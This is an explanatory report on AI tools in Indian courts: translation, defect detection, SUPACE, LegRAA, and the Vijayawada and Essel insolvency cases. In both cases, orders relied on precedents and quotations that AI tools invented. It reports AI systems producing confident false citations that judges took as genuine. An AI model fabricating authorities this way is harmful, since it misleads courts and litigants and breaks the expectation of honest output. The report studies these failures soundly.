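The disclaimer that only the English version has legal force has some justification, because if the Hindi had legal force too, every loose phrase in it could start a new dispute about what the Court had decided. But the disclaimer leaves the risk of a mistranslation with readers who can't check the English, the people the translation is for. The Supreme Court has also asked High Courts to publicise the translations to police and revenue departments, bar associations and law colleges. A wrong word in a ruling on arrest could end up in a police training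 session, where nobody would have a reason to open the original.

In 2025 the Supreme Court named translation accuracy and the need to verify machine translations by hand among its main challenges with AI, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in the Judicial System* (2025). The Court also told the ministry that it had not assessed the impact of adopting AI. The only accuracy figure available is a target of at least 90 per cent. Registry officials said they were testing the tools to reach it, according to ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*.

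If the registry has kept its machine drafts, the Court could easily compare them with the vetted versions to see how often vetters made changes and which legal terms the software repeatedly gets wrong. A recurring error, such as the translation of "leave granted", should be corrected once in the software, not by hand in thousands of judgments. The comparison would miss errors that the vetters overlooked. Those errors matter more to readers who rely on the translations, such as the farmer in Tamil Nadu, and to measure them the Court would need a second person to check a few hundred published translations against the English.

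### Defects that the software finds and defects that it misses

The Supreme Court's registry built its filing-defect tool with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Optical character recognition turns scanned pages into text, and a model trained on thousands of past filings checks each new filing for known types of defects in content and format. The tool also extracts case details for the Court's records.

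By March 2025 the registry had given a prototype to 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, and asked for their feedback, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025). In August 2026 the official figure was still 200 lawyers, and the tool was still being connected to the Court's e-filing and case management systems. The registry may also have commercial help. The Blavatnik School of Government lists the Supreme Court and sixteen High Courts as users of Nyaay AI, a platform whose products include defect detection, but doesn't specify which products each court uses.

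When the IIT Madras tool flags a problem in a petition, a registry official can quickly look it up and decide whether to raise an objection. The flag does not itself reject the petition. According to the Press Information Bureau, the aim is to catch defects early so that lawyers can fix them sooner.

The problem is the defects that the software misses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 petitions have a defect. The software flags 310 petitions, of which 250 are defective and 60 are fine, and passes the remaining 50 defective petitions as clean. About four in five flags are correct, but one in six defective petitions gets through.

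The lawyers who receive the 60 false alarms will know about them straight away. Some will complain, and the registry will learn that the software misreads, say, a particular style of affidavit. Others will add the unnecessary page because that is quicker than arguing. The lawyers whose petitions contain the 50 missed defects won't complain, because they and the registry believe the petitions are in order. A missing annexure may come to light only when a judge asks for it at a hearing and has to adjourn the case, and by then few people will connect the delay with the software.

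This makes feedback from 200 lawyers a one-sided test of the tool. They can report false alarms, but not defects that both they and the software missed. If the developers respond by making the tool flag less, the lawyers will be happier but more defects will get through. To measure how many defects the tool misses, registry officials would have to check a random sample of unflagged petitions in full by hand. A sample of a hundred would give a rough estimate.

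Officials also missed defects before the software was introduced, since a tired official with forty petitions to check can overlook an annexure. Bhaskar and colleagues expect the tool to reduce human error and make scrutiny more consistent, and it may do both. A fair test would compare officials working alone with officials using the software on the same petitions, and the Court could run it before the pilot ends.

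### What a judge sees in SUPACE

SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency, helps judges navigate large case files. The Blavatnik School of Government describes four parts. The file preview converts PDFs into searchable text. A chatbot answers typed or spoken questions about the case and suggests further ones. A "logic gate" sorts extracted facts under the headings synopsis, frequently asked questions, evidence and case law. The last is a notebook, a word processor where the judge can gather the extracted material into a summary and dictate notes.

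The description includes a search function but no link from each extracted fact to the page it came from. A judge who doubts a date in the chronology can search for it in the converted text, but that text may contain the same error. If the conversion turned 13 March into 18 March, both will show 18 March, and she will have to open the original scan to find the mistake. A link beside each fact to the scanned page would let her check it in seconds.

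Global Voices points out that neither judges nor litigants can know how SUPACE selects precedents.

Sources disagree about whether judges use SUPACE at all. Outlook India's *Supreme Court's Jurisdiction On AI*, an account of the December 2025 hearing on AI regulation, describes it as a working tool for dealing with the backlog. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) lists it among the tools that the Court has used without an overall framework. The government's statements are more cautious. In March 2025 the Ministry of Law and Justice described SUPACE as experimental and said any deployment would depend on buying specialised processors. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau still called it experimental and not yet deployed for regular judicial use, and the bureau's August list of AI pilots omits it.

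The government's version seems more reliable because the ministry was relaying information from the Court and gave a specific reason for the delay. Both versions could be true if a few judges have tried the system on real files. As of late 2026, there is no good evidence that the Court uses SUPACE in its daily work.

### LegRAA and the law clerk

LegRAA, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant, is further along. It uses generative AI to turn pleadings, judgments and statutes into briefs, summaries arranged by issue and lists of precedents. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, it draws on more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments. The Ministry of Law and Justice told Parliament in March 2025 that the Court was neither using nor considering any system to predict case outcomes.

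A fixed collection of real judgments should help prevent citations of invented cases, provided that the tool can cite nothing outside it. It is unclear from official descriptions whether LegRAA has that restriction or whether its summaries link to the passages they are based on. A judge can check a summary in a minute if it points to paragraph 41 of a judgment, but if it gives only the name of the case, she may have to read ninety pages, which she probably won't do on a busy day.

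Trial judges must follow the rulings of their own High Court as well as those of the Supreme Court. If LegRAA searches only Supreme Court judgments, its list for a trial judge in Kerala could be accurate but omit the High Court ruling that decides her case.

According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the National Informatics Centre has also built a search assistant for Supreme Court judges that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The School doesn't make clear whether this is LegRAA or another tool. Such a system searches a database for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them but can still misread them.

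In the Supreme Court, a law clerk, usually a young lawyer who prepares material for one judge, will often check the research. Bhaskar and colleagues give clerks the most exact instructions for checking AI output that accompany any of the Court's tools. A clerk must confirm that every case, statute and article exists and supports the legal position attributed to it, compare quotations with the source, and rely only on authoritative material. She is responsible for the accuracy of the research, and unethical use of AI counts as professional misconduct.

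A clerk who follows these instructions will catch an invented case and most false summaries. She won't find a contrary ruling that the software left out unless she runs her own search, which the instructions don't require. She would preferably do this before seeing the AI's list, so that it doesn't shape her idea of which cases are relevant. The instructions accompany a general guideline that language models should not replace reliable sources of legal research. For a court testing LegRAA, a research assistant built on generative AI, the sensible way to follow that guideline is to use the tool to find possible cases and rely only on the law report to verify them.

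The clerk's work can also make the judge less careful, because a judge who receives a tidy memo from a trusted clerk has little reason to repeat the work and may not know which parts came from software. Chief Justice Surya Kant said at the December 2025 hearing that "Judges must cross-check", according to Outlook India. If the clerk noted which paragraph she had read in each case, the judge could check two or three of those paragraphs and get a fair idea of the rest.

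A related tool, AI Saransh, condenses the parties' pleadings into a short summary for the judge. Official accounts describe it only as an aid for judges. The lawyers who wrote the pleadings are best placed to check the summary, since each side would notice at once if its main argument were missing. Showing it to both sides before the hearing would allow this check with almost no extra work for the Court.

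### Transcripts of the Court's hearings

Since February 2023 the Court has used AI to transcribe arguments before Constitution Benches, the panels of five or more judges that decide major constitutional questions. The text appears on screens in the courtroom, and the Court later posts the transcript on its website. In February 2026 the Court was gradually extending the system to ordinary hearing days, according to the Press Information Bureau. Errors in these transcripts matter less than errors in the trial-court depositions that Adalat AI records in Kerala, because a lawyer's argument is not evidence. They are also easier to catch, because lawyers can read the transcripts online and have good reason to report mistakes that misstate their arguments.

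## A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh relies on four invented precedents

The Supreme Court chose its own research tools and, at least on paper, assigned someone to check their output. A trial judge who tries a chatbot on her own has no such arrangement. In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, used an AI tool for the first time and issued an order citing four precedents that the tool had invented. The High Court let her order stand because the law in it was right. The Supreme Court then declared that basing a decision on invented precedents would be misconduct.

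### A quarrel over land

The case is *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*. The fullest account is Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari's High Court judgment, *Civil Revision Petition No:2487 of 2025*.

The plaintiffs sued in 2019 for a permanent injunction, a court order barring the defendants from some act for good. One question was whether the disputed land fell inside a plot the first defendant had bought in 1989. To find out, the High Court told the trial court in December 2024 to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports back. The local government surveyor was to help the commissioner.

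The report arrived in July 2025, and the defendants asked the judge to strike it out. They alleged that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had gone without the surveyor. The plaintiffs denied any collusion. On 19 August 2025 the judge refused. She gave conventional reasons: a commissioner's report is one piece of evidence among others, the defendants had no concrete proof of collusion, and they could cross-examine at trial. She cited four rulings in the order.

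The defendants went to the High Court. Their lawyer, M. Venkata Siva Teja, told Tilhari that the four rulings were not available under their citations or the names of the parties. By 26 September, 38 days after the order, the High Court had asked the trial judge for an explanation.

That is quick, but it depended on the losing side having a lawyer who looked up the cited cases and the money to go to a higher court. A poorer defendant might well have had to accept a decision based on the four invented rulings.

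### Looking up the four citations

The table gives the citations as they appear in the Supreme Court of India's order of 27 February, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). SCC stands for *Supreme Court Cases*, a commercial law report. A case cited as "(2013) 14 SCC 95" should begin on page 95 of the fourteenth volume for 2013.

| Citation | How to test it |
|---|---|
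| Subramani v. M. Natarajan (2013) 14 SCC 95 | Open volume 14 for 2013 at page 95. Both names are common in south India, so a search by name alone could turn up a real but unrelated case. |
| Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy (1071) 2 SCC 68 | No such volume can exist, because the Supreme Court dates from 1950. Try volume 2 for 1971 at page 68, then search for the names. |
| Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha (2006) 5 SCC 551 | Open volume 5 for 2006 at page 551. If a different case is on that page, the citation is wrong, but the names may still lead to a real case printed elsewhere. |
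| Gajanan v. Ramdas (2015) 6 SCC 223 | Open volume 6 for 2015 at page 223. With a single name on each side, a name search will need a date limit to be of any use. |

The name searches can start on the Supreme Court's e-SCR portal. In ThePrint's *Restriction vs regulation* (2026), the advocate Manu Abhishek Bhardwaj says cross-checking citations in a database or reference book takes under ten minutes. Even if he meant ten minutes per citation, the judge could have checked all four in forty minutes.

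A failed name search does not prove that a case is invented. The case-law website Indian Kanoon files the High Court's own judgment in this dispute under the wrong parties, as Tilhari (2026), *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority is an English body that had no connection to the land in Vijayawada, but it was a party to a 2025 English case that Tilhari quotes, in which someone had cited many fake authorities. The Authority's lawyers listed 27 suspect citations, and the English judge thought they had wrongly criticised two of them. One of the two was a real case with its name misspelled, "Osborne" for "Osborn".

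The year 1071 may be the same kind of ordinary mistake, a mistyped 1971. The 9 and the 0 are next to each other on a keyboard, and an AI tool that invents a citation usually gives it a believable year. The figure already appears in the High Court's judgment, so if it is a typing mistake, it was made by the trial judge, her typist or someone at the High Court. That judgment has other slips, giving the commissioner's report two dates and one of the applications two years.

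Correcting the year would not make the citation genuine, since the trial judge later searched for the case and could not find it. Both higher courts copied the year "1071" without comment, even though they were writing about false citations. SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents*, which comes from the publisher of the law report, repeats it too. Live Law's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) prints 1971 without noting the change. People seem to read citations without thinking about what the numbers mean, which makes it harder to spot a fake.

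A judge who checks only that a cited case exists can still accept a faulty citation. Tilhari quotes a second English judgment, about a claimant whose side had submitted 45 citations. Eighteen were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point.

### The judge's explanation

The trial judge reported to the High Court that she had used an AI tool for the first time, that it had displayed the four references, and that she had believed them to be genuine and relevant. Neither higher court named the tool. Once the High Court asked, she searched the law journals and the official databases and could not trace any of the references. She wrote that she had not meant to misquote anything and would take greater care in future to verify citations from authoritative sources. Tilhari accepted the report.

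Her later search shows fairly clearly which of the five conditions for an effective check had failed. The journals and databases were presumably available in August too, so she had an independent source. She knew how to search it and had full authority to leave a citation out of her own order. Her caseload that week is not on record, and she may have been very busy, but this check takes minutes.

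She lacked the fifth condition, a reason to look, because of a gap in the second, skill. She could use a legal database but apparently didn't know that an AI tool can make up a case. Lawyers make the same mistake. The senior advocate Percival Billimoria told ThePrint that several fundamentally misunderstand generative AI and must learn that it is not a database of authorities. Kerala's policy, issued exactly one month before her order, would have required her to verify the citations meticulously, but it binds only Kerala's courts.

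*Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) and ThePrint report that a litigant had cited the invented precedents. The judge's own account contradicts this, and she had no obvious motive to take the blame for someone else's research.

When a lawyer cites a precedent, the other side can look it up before the judge rules, and has good reason to. When the judge finds a precedent herself after the hearing, the parties first see it in the order, and by then their only remedy is to go to a higher court. *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant has observed that AI is adding to the courts' work because staff must now verify that citations exist. But staff who check lawyers' filings will not see the precedents a judge adds in her chamber.

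An easy safeguard would be for a judge to send both lawyers a list of any authorities she has found herself and give them a day or two to respond. In Vijayawada, the defendants' lawyer would probably have replied that he couldn't find any of the four.

### Why the High Court let the order stand

In his judgment of 21 January 2026, Tilhari writes that courts should prefer "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence" and that trial courts using AI must stay vigilant. He lists the harm that fictitious rulings do, including the time the other side spends exposing them. But he rejects the defendants' argument.

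They had argued that an order resting on rulings that don't exist can't stand. Tilhari thought this depended on the law the judge had applied. If she had stated the law correctly and applied it correctly to the facts, the mere mention of non-existent rulings was no ground for setting her order aside. The order would have to be set aside if the principle was not the law, or if she had applied it wrongly because of what the AI tool had supplied.

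Tilhari then found real authority for the trial judge's decision. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a commissioner's report is evidence in the suit, and the parties may question the commissioner in open court with the judge's permission. In *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court held that such a report is prima facie evidence, meaning that it counts unless someone rebuts it, and that either side may dispute it. In a later case about a transport company, the Supreme Court held that a commissioner's report helps the court but doesn't bind it. The trial judge had taken the same view but cited invented cases to support it. Because the defendants could still challenge the report at trial, her order had not harmed them, and Tilhari dismissed their petition.

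This argument is sensible but limited. Judges sometimes give a bad reason for a correct ruling, and a higher court that set aside every such ruling would have little time for other cases. This suit was more than six years old, and the question of the commissioner had already gone to the High Court once. If Tilhari had set the order aside, another hearing might well have produced the same order with better citations.

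The test is weaker where the law leaves the judge a choice. The provision that makes the commissioner's report evidence also allows a dissatisfied court to order a further inquiry. The defendants complained that the commissioner had ignored an instruction to bring a surveyor. One judge might have sent the commissioner back with a surveyor and another might have left the matter for cross-examination, and both would have applied the law correctly. Tilhari could show that the trial judge's choice was lawful, but he couldn't show, and perhaps nobody could, that she would have made the same choice without the four Supreme Court rulings the tool invented.

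His approach also leaves the checking to the wrong people. The defendants' lawyer discovered that the rulings did not exist, and Tilhari supplied real ones. The defendants got nothing for exposing the fakes, not even their costs. A lawyer who reads the judgment will conclude that there is little point in checking a judge's citations unless the law also looks wrong, so invented citations attached to sound law will stay on the record.

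### The Supreme Court's order

The defendants asked the Supreme Court for leave to appeal. On 27 February 2026, Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took up the case, writing that they did so out of concern about the process of adjudication and not because of the decision on the merits. They wrote that a decision based on fake judgments would be more than an error: "It would be a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow."

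They sent notices to the Attorney General and the Solicitor General, the government's two most senior lawyers, and to the Bar Council of India. They appointed Shyam Divan, a senior advocate, as an independent adviser to the Court. They also barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report while the petition is pending.

The last direction temporarily gave the defendants much of what two courts had refused them. It leaves the plaintiffs unable to use the report even though, by the judge's account, they had no part in the false citations.

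The two courts were partly answering different questions. Tilhari had to decide whether the order was valid, while Narasimha and Aradhe considered whether the conduct behind it was acceptable. An order can be legally correct even if the judge was careless in writing it. In an insolvency case in July 2026, however, the Supreme Court went further and ruled that a decision based on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of law", according to the news agency IANS in *SC Warns Against AI-Generated Fake Judgments, Orders Zero Tolerance* (2026). Tilhari's test is hard to reconcile with that ruling.

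In its February order, the bench made no finding against the trial judge and did not name her. It did not explain whether an honest belief that the rulings were real matters, or what the legal consequence would be. Disciplining a trial judge is normally up to her High Court, which had already accepted her explanation. Sindoora VNL, who represents the defendants in the Supreme Court, told Pandit and Zaffar that "we have to see how far they are willing to take it."

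### Divan's advice and the hearing in May

Divan gave his first reported advice on 5 May 2026. According to Yadav's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment, Supreme Court asks BCI*, Divan referred the bench to the recommendations and guidelines in a white paper on AI from the Court's research centre as a possible starting point. The white paper, by Bhaskar and colleagues, includes instructions for law clerks to confirm that every case exists and supports the point it is cited for. Following those instructions would have exposed all four citations. But a junior civil judge may have no law clerk, so someone would have to rewrite the instructions for judges who do their own research.

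The bench asked where responsibility lies when the research happens at the judge's end and a non-existent judgment gets into an order, "whether by mistake or otherwise". But its main request that day was for the Bar Council to set up a committee of experts, including outsiders, and report back. It made this request orally, without a formal order. The Bar Council has no power over judges, so it was an odd choice for a case in which the judge did the research.

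The bench also traced the problem to India's lack of "sovereign" language models, meaning models built and controlled in India. It thought hallucinations were inevitable with the open-source algorithms now in use, and favoured an Indian model and a national database. The database would help by making citations easier to look up. The case for the model is much weaker. Sudipto Ghosh has built one, InLegalLLaMA, on Indian statutes and judgments, and he told Pandit and Zaffar that such systems can still give confident but incorrect answers if people use them without verification.

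The Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, wanted to consult the IT ministry before giving his views. The bench set the next hearing for 26 May, according to Shrivastava. The bench also said that the Supreme Court's AI committee had nearly finished the draft national regulations, which came out in June. The committee later extended the comment deadline to 15 July, according to a notice on the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026).

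### Does the word "misconduct" help?

The word is justified because a judge who has read about the Vijayawada case now has a reason to look up citations, which the judge in that case did not have. Checking them takes ten minutes with a database and could save a career. The word also suits this kind of failure because any judge can find out whether a Supreme Court ruling exists, whereas nobody can promise to catch every wrong word in a transcript.

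But a judge deciding whether to admit that she used AI faces the same threat. Suppose a magistrate learns from a colleague that chatbots invent cases. He looks up the three rulings cited in an order he wrote last winter and finds only two. If he reports this, he gives his High Court evidence for a misconduct charge. If he keeps quiet, probably nobody will ever search for the third ruling. The parties to that case would benefit from his honesty, but they don't know they have a problem.

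By contrast, a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court was open about using ChatGPT in March 2023, before anyone had spoken of misconduct. While hearing a bail application from a man charged with murder, he asked ChatGPT about the law on bail where an assault involved cruelty. He refused bail and disclosed the query in his written order, according to Pandit and Zaffar. Legal advocates responded by warning that ChatGPT invents facts and picks up bias from its training data.

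The warnings were fair, but people could give them only because the 2023 judge had disclosed that he used ChatGPT. His disclosure also let the accused man's lawyer know that there was an answer to challenge, though it didn't make the answer correct and is no substitute for looking things up. In the Vijayawada case, the High Court had to write to the judge to learn where her citations came from. If the 2023 judge were hearing that application today, he would have a good reason to ask ChatGPT his question and not mention it in the order.

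High Courts have also reacted differently to the same mistake. In March 2025, in *Sammaan Capital v. Mantri Infrastructure*, Justice R. Devdas of the Karnataka High Court found that a city civil judge in Bengaluru had cited two rulings that did not exist. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Devdas that the plaintiffs had not cited them. Devdas called for further investigation and appropriate action. Ten months later, Tilhari accepted an explanation and took no further action. A trial judge considering whether to admit such a mistake therefore can't know which response to expect.

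Judges whose citations are real also have reason to fear scrutiny of their AI use. Bar and Bench reported in May 2026 that the Delhi High Court would examine a claim by the airline Akasa Air that a district court had used AI in a judgment. Whatever the merits of that claim, losing parties will look for signs of AI if finding them might undo a ruling. A judge who discloses a harmless use, such as asking a chatbot to explain an engineering term, makes those signs easier to find.

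Lawyers already face a clearer version of the rule, and it hasn't made all of them candid. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments* that the Court's July ruling held that an advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct. The Court later criticised a lawyer who had tried to blame their clients for a compilation of fake judgments, according to Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*. One lawyer's behaviour is weak evidence about judges, who have no clients to blame, though some could blame their clerks or typists.

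The July ruling used a milder term for judges. *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026) reports that a judge's reliance on non-existent precedents would be a "serious lapse". It is unclear whether the Court meant to retreat from its February language. A judge could reasonably take "serious lapse" to mean a reprimand and "misconduct" to mean a lost promotion, so the choice of term would affect what she admits.

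The July wording about advocates suggests a way to keep most of the deterrent. Under that wording, the misconduct is failing to verify, which a judge can always avoid, rather than using AI. High Courts could apply the same rule to their trial judges and treat a mistake that a judge reports herself more leniently than one that a losing party uncovers. They could also ask for a line in the order, such as "I found these two rulings with an AI tool and have read both in the law report." A judge who had not read them would have to lie to sign it, and the losing side would know which rulings to look up first.

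## Invented precedents pass an insolvency tribunal and its appeal body

The trial judge in Vijayawada did her research alone, and the losing side exposed its flaws within weeks. In Mumbai, two members of an insolvency tribunal signed an order in August 2024 that rested partly on invented rulings, and an appeal body upheld it a year later. Roughly twenty months after the order, a lawyer told the Supreme Court about the false citations. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe, who had also taken up the Vijayawada case, set aside the order and the appeal ruling on 2 July 2026.

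### A promise to repay another company's loan

The National Company Law Tribunal hears insolvency cases against companies, and appeals go to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal. A lender who proves that a company has defaulted on a debt can have the company put into an insolvency process. An outside professional then takes over from the directors, and nobody may sue the company while the process lasts.

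In December 2013 Jammu and Kashmir Bank agreed to lend ₹200 crore to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company. Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group, guaranteed the loan and mortgaged 196 acres at Gorai in Mumbai. The borrower defaulted, and the bank claimed ₹87.43 crore from Essel.

By then Essel no longer owned the land. In 2014 the Bombay High Court had approved two reorganisations that moved the land to one group company and then to another. Essel argued that its duty under the guarantee had moved too. It also pointed to a 2017 letter renewing the loan, in which the bank asked the new owner for a guarantee and did not mention Essel's.

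The bank replied that a mortgage and a guarantee are separate promises, and that only liabilities tied to the land had been transferred. Clause 8 of the guarantee supported the bank's case, because it provided that a merger would not end the guarantee. The tribunal accepted the bank's argument on 28 August 2024.

### Six citations

The tribunal cited a Supreme Court ruling for each of six steps in its reasoning and printed a passage from it in quotation marks. The first two columns below come from the National Company Law Tribunal's *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2024), and the third from the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026).

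| Case as the tribunal cited it | What the tribunal used it for | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|---|
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The guarantee survived a renewal letter that did not mention it | The number belongs to a case with another name, and the paragraph does not exist |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Asking for a second guarantee does not cancel the first | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph |
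| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | A guarantee survives a corporate reorganisation | Non-existent citation |
| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | A petition can succeed without a date of default | Non-existent citation |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | A secured lender keeps its rights after the land changes hands | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph |
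| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | A general power of attorney allows a bank officer to file the case | Non-existent citation |

Looking up the six citations would have exposed four of them. The other two each led to a case with the right name at the right page of the law report, so a reader would have had to search the judgment for the quoted words to catch them.

Five of the six quotations describe the Supreme Court from the outside, in phrases such as "The Court emphasized" and "The Court allowed flexibility". This was a clue that they were invented, since judges don't usually write about their own ruling that way while giving it. But law reports print editors' summaries above the judgments, and a busy reader could easily have mistaken the quotations for those.

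The order also contained real reasons. The tribunal quoted the guarantee at length and read the power of attorney for itself. On the main question, whether the guarantee had survived the reorganisation, it called the invented ICICI Bank ruling "instrumental". It did not quote Clause 8, which deals with nearly the same point.

### The tribunal's own research

The bank filed an affidavit in the Supreme Court stating that its counsel had not cited the six rulings and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2024 order supports its account. In that order, the tribunal mentions one precedent when summarising Essel's arguments and none when summarising the bank's.

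The technical member wrote the order and the judicial member joined it, but there is no record of who ran the search or with which tool. The Supreme Court recorded no explanation from the tribunal's members, whereas the trial judge in Vijayawada had to explain herself to her High Court. The Supreme Court treated the passages as AI output, which they almost certainly were, since few people would bother to write a fluent false paragraph and attribute it to a real case.

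### How the citations got through the appeal

An invented precedent cited by one of the parties can be discovered before the ruling. *MP HC slams State for citing 'fictitious' SC ruling, blames AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court rebuked the state government for relying on a Supreme Court judgment that does not exist. The state had cited the case in its pleadings, so there was time to discover that it was fake. The court quashed the dismissal of the police officer who had sued.

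The bank and Essel, like the parties in Vijayawada, first saw the invented rulings in the order. They could still challenge those rulings on appeal, but by then their incentives had changed.

The bank's lawyers were in the best position to notice, because the order in their favour relied on six Supreme Court rulings they had never cited. A careful lawyer would want to read those rulings before defending the order, but finding a fake could only hurt the bank. Essel's side had good reason to check, but in the Supreme Court's account of the appeal, Essel's suspended director, Pooja Ramesh Singh, argued only about the reorganisation and the 2017 letter. That is understandable, because lawyers preparing an appeal normally focus on whether a precedent applies, and few would think to ask whether it exists.

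The appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal on 11 September 2025, finding no error in the Mumbai order, according to Informist's *NCLAT OKs order to admit Jammu & Kashmir Bk IBC plea* (2025). One paragraph of its judgment listed all six cases with their citations, which somebody had copied without looking up the cases. TaxGuru describes this as an endorsement of the precedents, while Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment* reports that the appellate tribunal only recorded them. The paragraph, which the Supreme Court reproduces, reads like a summary of what the lower tribunal had done, and the appellate tribunal gave clause 8 as a reason of its own.

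The Supreme Court explained that courts and tribunals implicitly trust lawyers on the precedents they cite, and that checking every one would be a hardship. That is true, but it doesn't fit this case, in which no lawyer had cited the six precedents and the appellate tribunal had instead trusted another tribunal.

Singh's senior advocate, Madhavi Divan, raised the matter in the Supreme Court in spring 2026. Bar and Bench reports that she at first said she could verify only two of the citations. Those two were presumably the cases that had been cited correctly, but the quotations attributed to them also turned out to be invented.

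### "No decision in the eyes of the law"

Narasimha and Aradhe declared zero tolerance for citing or relying on unverified AI-generated precedents, whether by lawyers or judges. They compared such material to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because both are invisible until the damage is done. However, anyone who checked a law report could have detected the invented precedents in this case.

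A decision that relies on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and courts must set it aside. The bench therefore cancelled both tribunals' decisions and sent the bank's petition back to the tribunal in Mumbai to be decided again on its merits, preferably within two weeks. Until then, the parties had to leave things as they stood.

The bench followed its oral request of May with a formal direction to the Bar Council, which must now also prescribe penalties for lawyers. It gave no such direction for tribunal members, although a tribunal had caused the problem. A month earlier, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh had addressed judges' accountability more directly. According to Verma (2026), in *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*, it held that the judge who writes an order is solely responsible for its accuracy.

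The bench also resolved that people must stay fully in charge of deciding cases and wanted a human in the loop "at every stage". The Essel case already had people at every stage. Two members issued the first order, lawyers on both sides read it, and an appellate tribunal reviewed it. They could have rejected the citations, and the members were answerable for what they signed, but none of them is known to have looked up a case before the Supreme Court appeal. Another reader would probably have assumed, like the others, that somebody had already checked.

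The judgment's footnotes include an English example of the same failure, in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI program had made up, and the supervising partners missed it. Another footnote describes a more promising approach. When England's regulator of solicitors approved Garfield Law, a firm that runs on AI, it noted that the firm's software would not be able to propose case law. This control doesn't depend on anyone being alert, but it doesn't help a judge who wants to use AI for research.

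### One fake among good reasons

In the paragraph that lays down the rule, the bench wrote that courts must set a decision aside "even if an iota" of fake material enters the decision-making, whether its bearing was direct or indirect. Under that wording, a single invented case voids an order that would stand without it. Ten paragraphs later, the bench referred more narrowly to a decision "based on" such material. Under the narrower wording, an order with five sound reasons and one invented case might survive.

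The appellate tribunal's judgment is the closest thing to a test, because it was overturned even though clause 8 supported it. The test is imperfect, since a judgment upholding a void order could hardly have remained in force.

Later courts have followed the broad version of the rule. In the Supreme Court of India's *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India & Anr* (2026), decided on 2 September, a different bench quoted the "iota" paragraph in full. A customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of ₹425 crore on a man accused of declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The judges looked up the authorities the officer had cited and found that some did not exist and some real cases did not support the points he cited them for. They cancelled the penalty without examining whether the man had misdeclared the diamonds, and sent the case to a different officer. The first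 officer's order also contained several fake citations, and no court has yet applied the rule to an order with only one, in a passage that did not affect the outcome.

The rule applies only to fake material that someone uses "as if it were a court precedent", so it does not cover a deposition with a missing "not" or a bad translation. It gives no test for telling an invented citation from a misprinted one, and losing parties will have an incentive to call every misprint a hallucination. It is also unclear how long the defect lasts. If such an order is no decision at all, the loser might try to raise the point years later, when the winner comes to enforce it.

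The rehearing in Mumbai is the best evidence of the delay and repeated work the rule can cause. Two new members heard the petition and decided it on 24 August 2026. This took 53 days instead of two weeks, and the decision came four days less than two years after the first order. In the National Company Law Tribunal's *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), they reached the same result, relying on the words of the guarantee, including clause 8, and on none of the six authorities. The first order might well have survived under the Andhra Pradesh High Court's view that correct law can save an order.

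The bank thus lost time because of an error it had not made. Delay matters in insolvency because a company's assets can lose value while its creditors wait. A lawyer who spots a fake precedent early could also keep quiet and raise it only after her client's other arguments have failed.

Still, the second order was better. Essel argued that the 2017 letter had replaced its guarantee, and cited three precedents. The new members explained what each had decided and why it didn't help Essel. Essel lost again, but this time it could check the reasons and challenge them. The strict rule also gives the losing side some redress, which the defendants in Vijayawada never got from their High Court. And under that rule, a higher court doesn't have to guess what a judge would have done without the fake precedent.

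The High Court in England took the opposite course in a case reported on 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) describes a challenge to the decision to continue prosecuting a child. The prosecution service's record cited a case that does not exist, but the judges found that this did not affect the outcome. The comparison is loose because the challenge concerned a prosecutor's decision, not a judgment.

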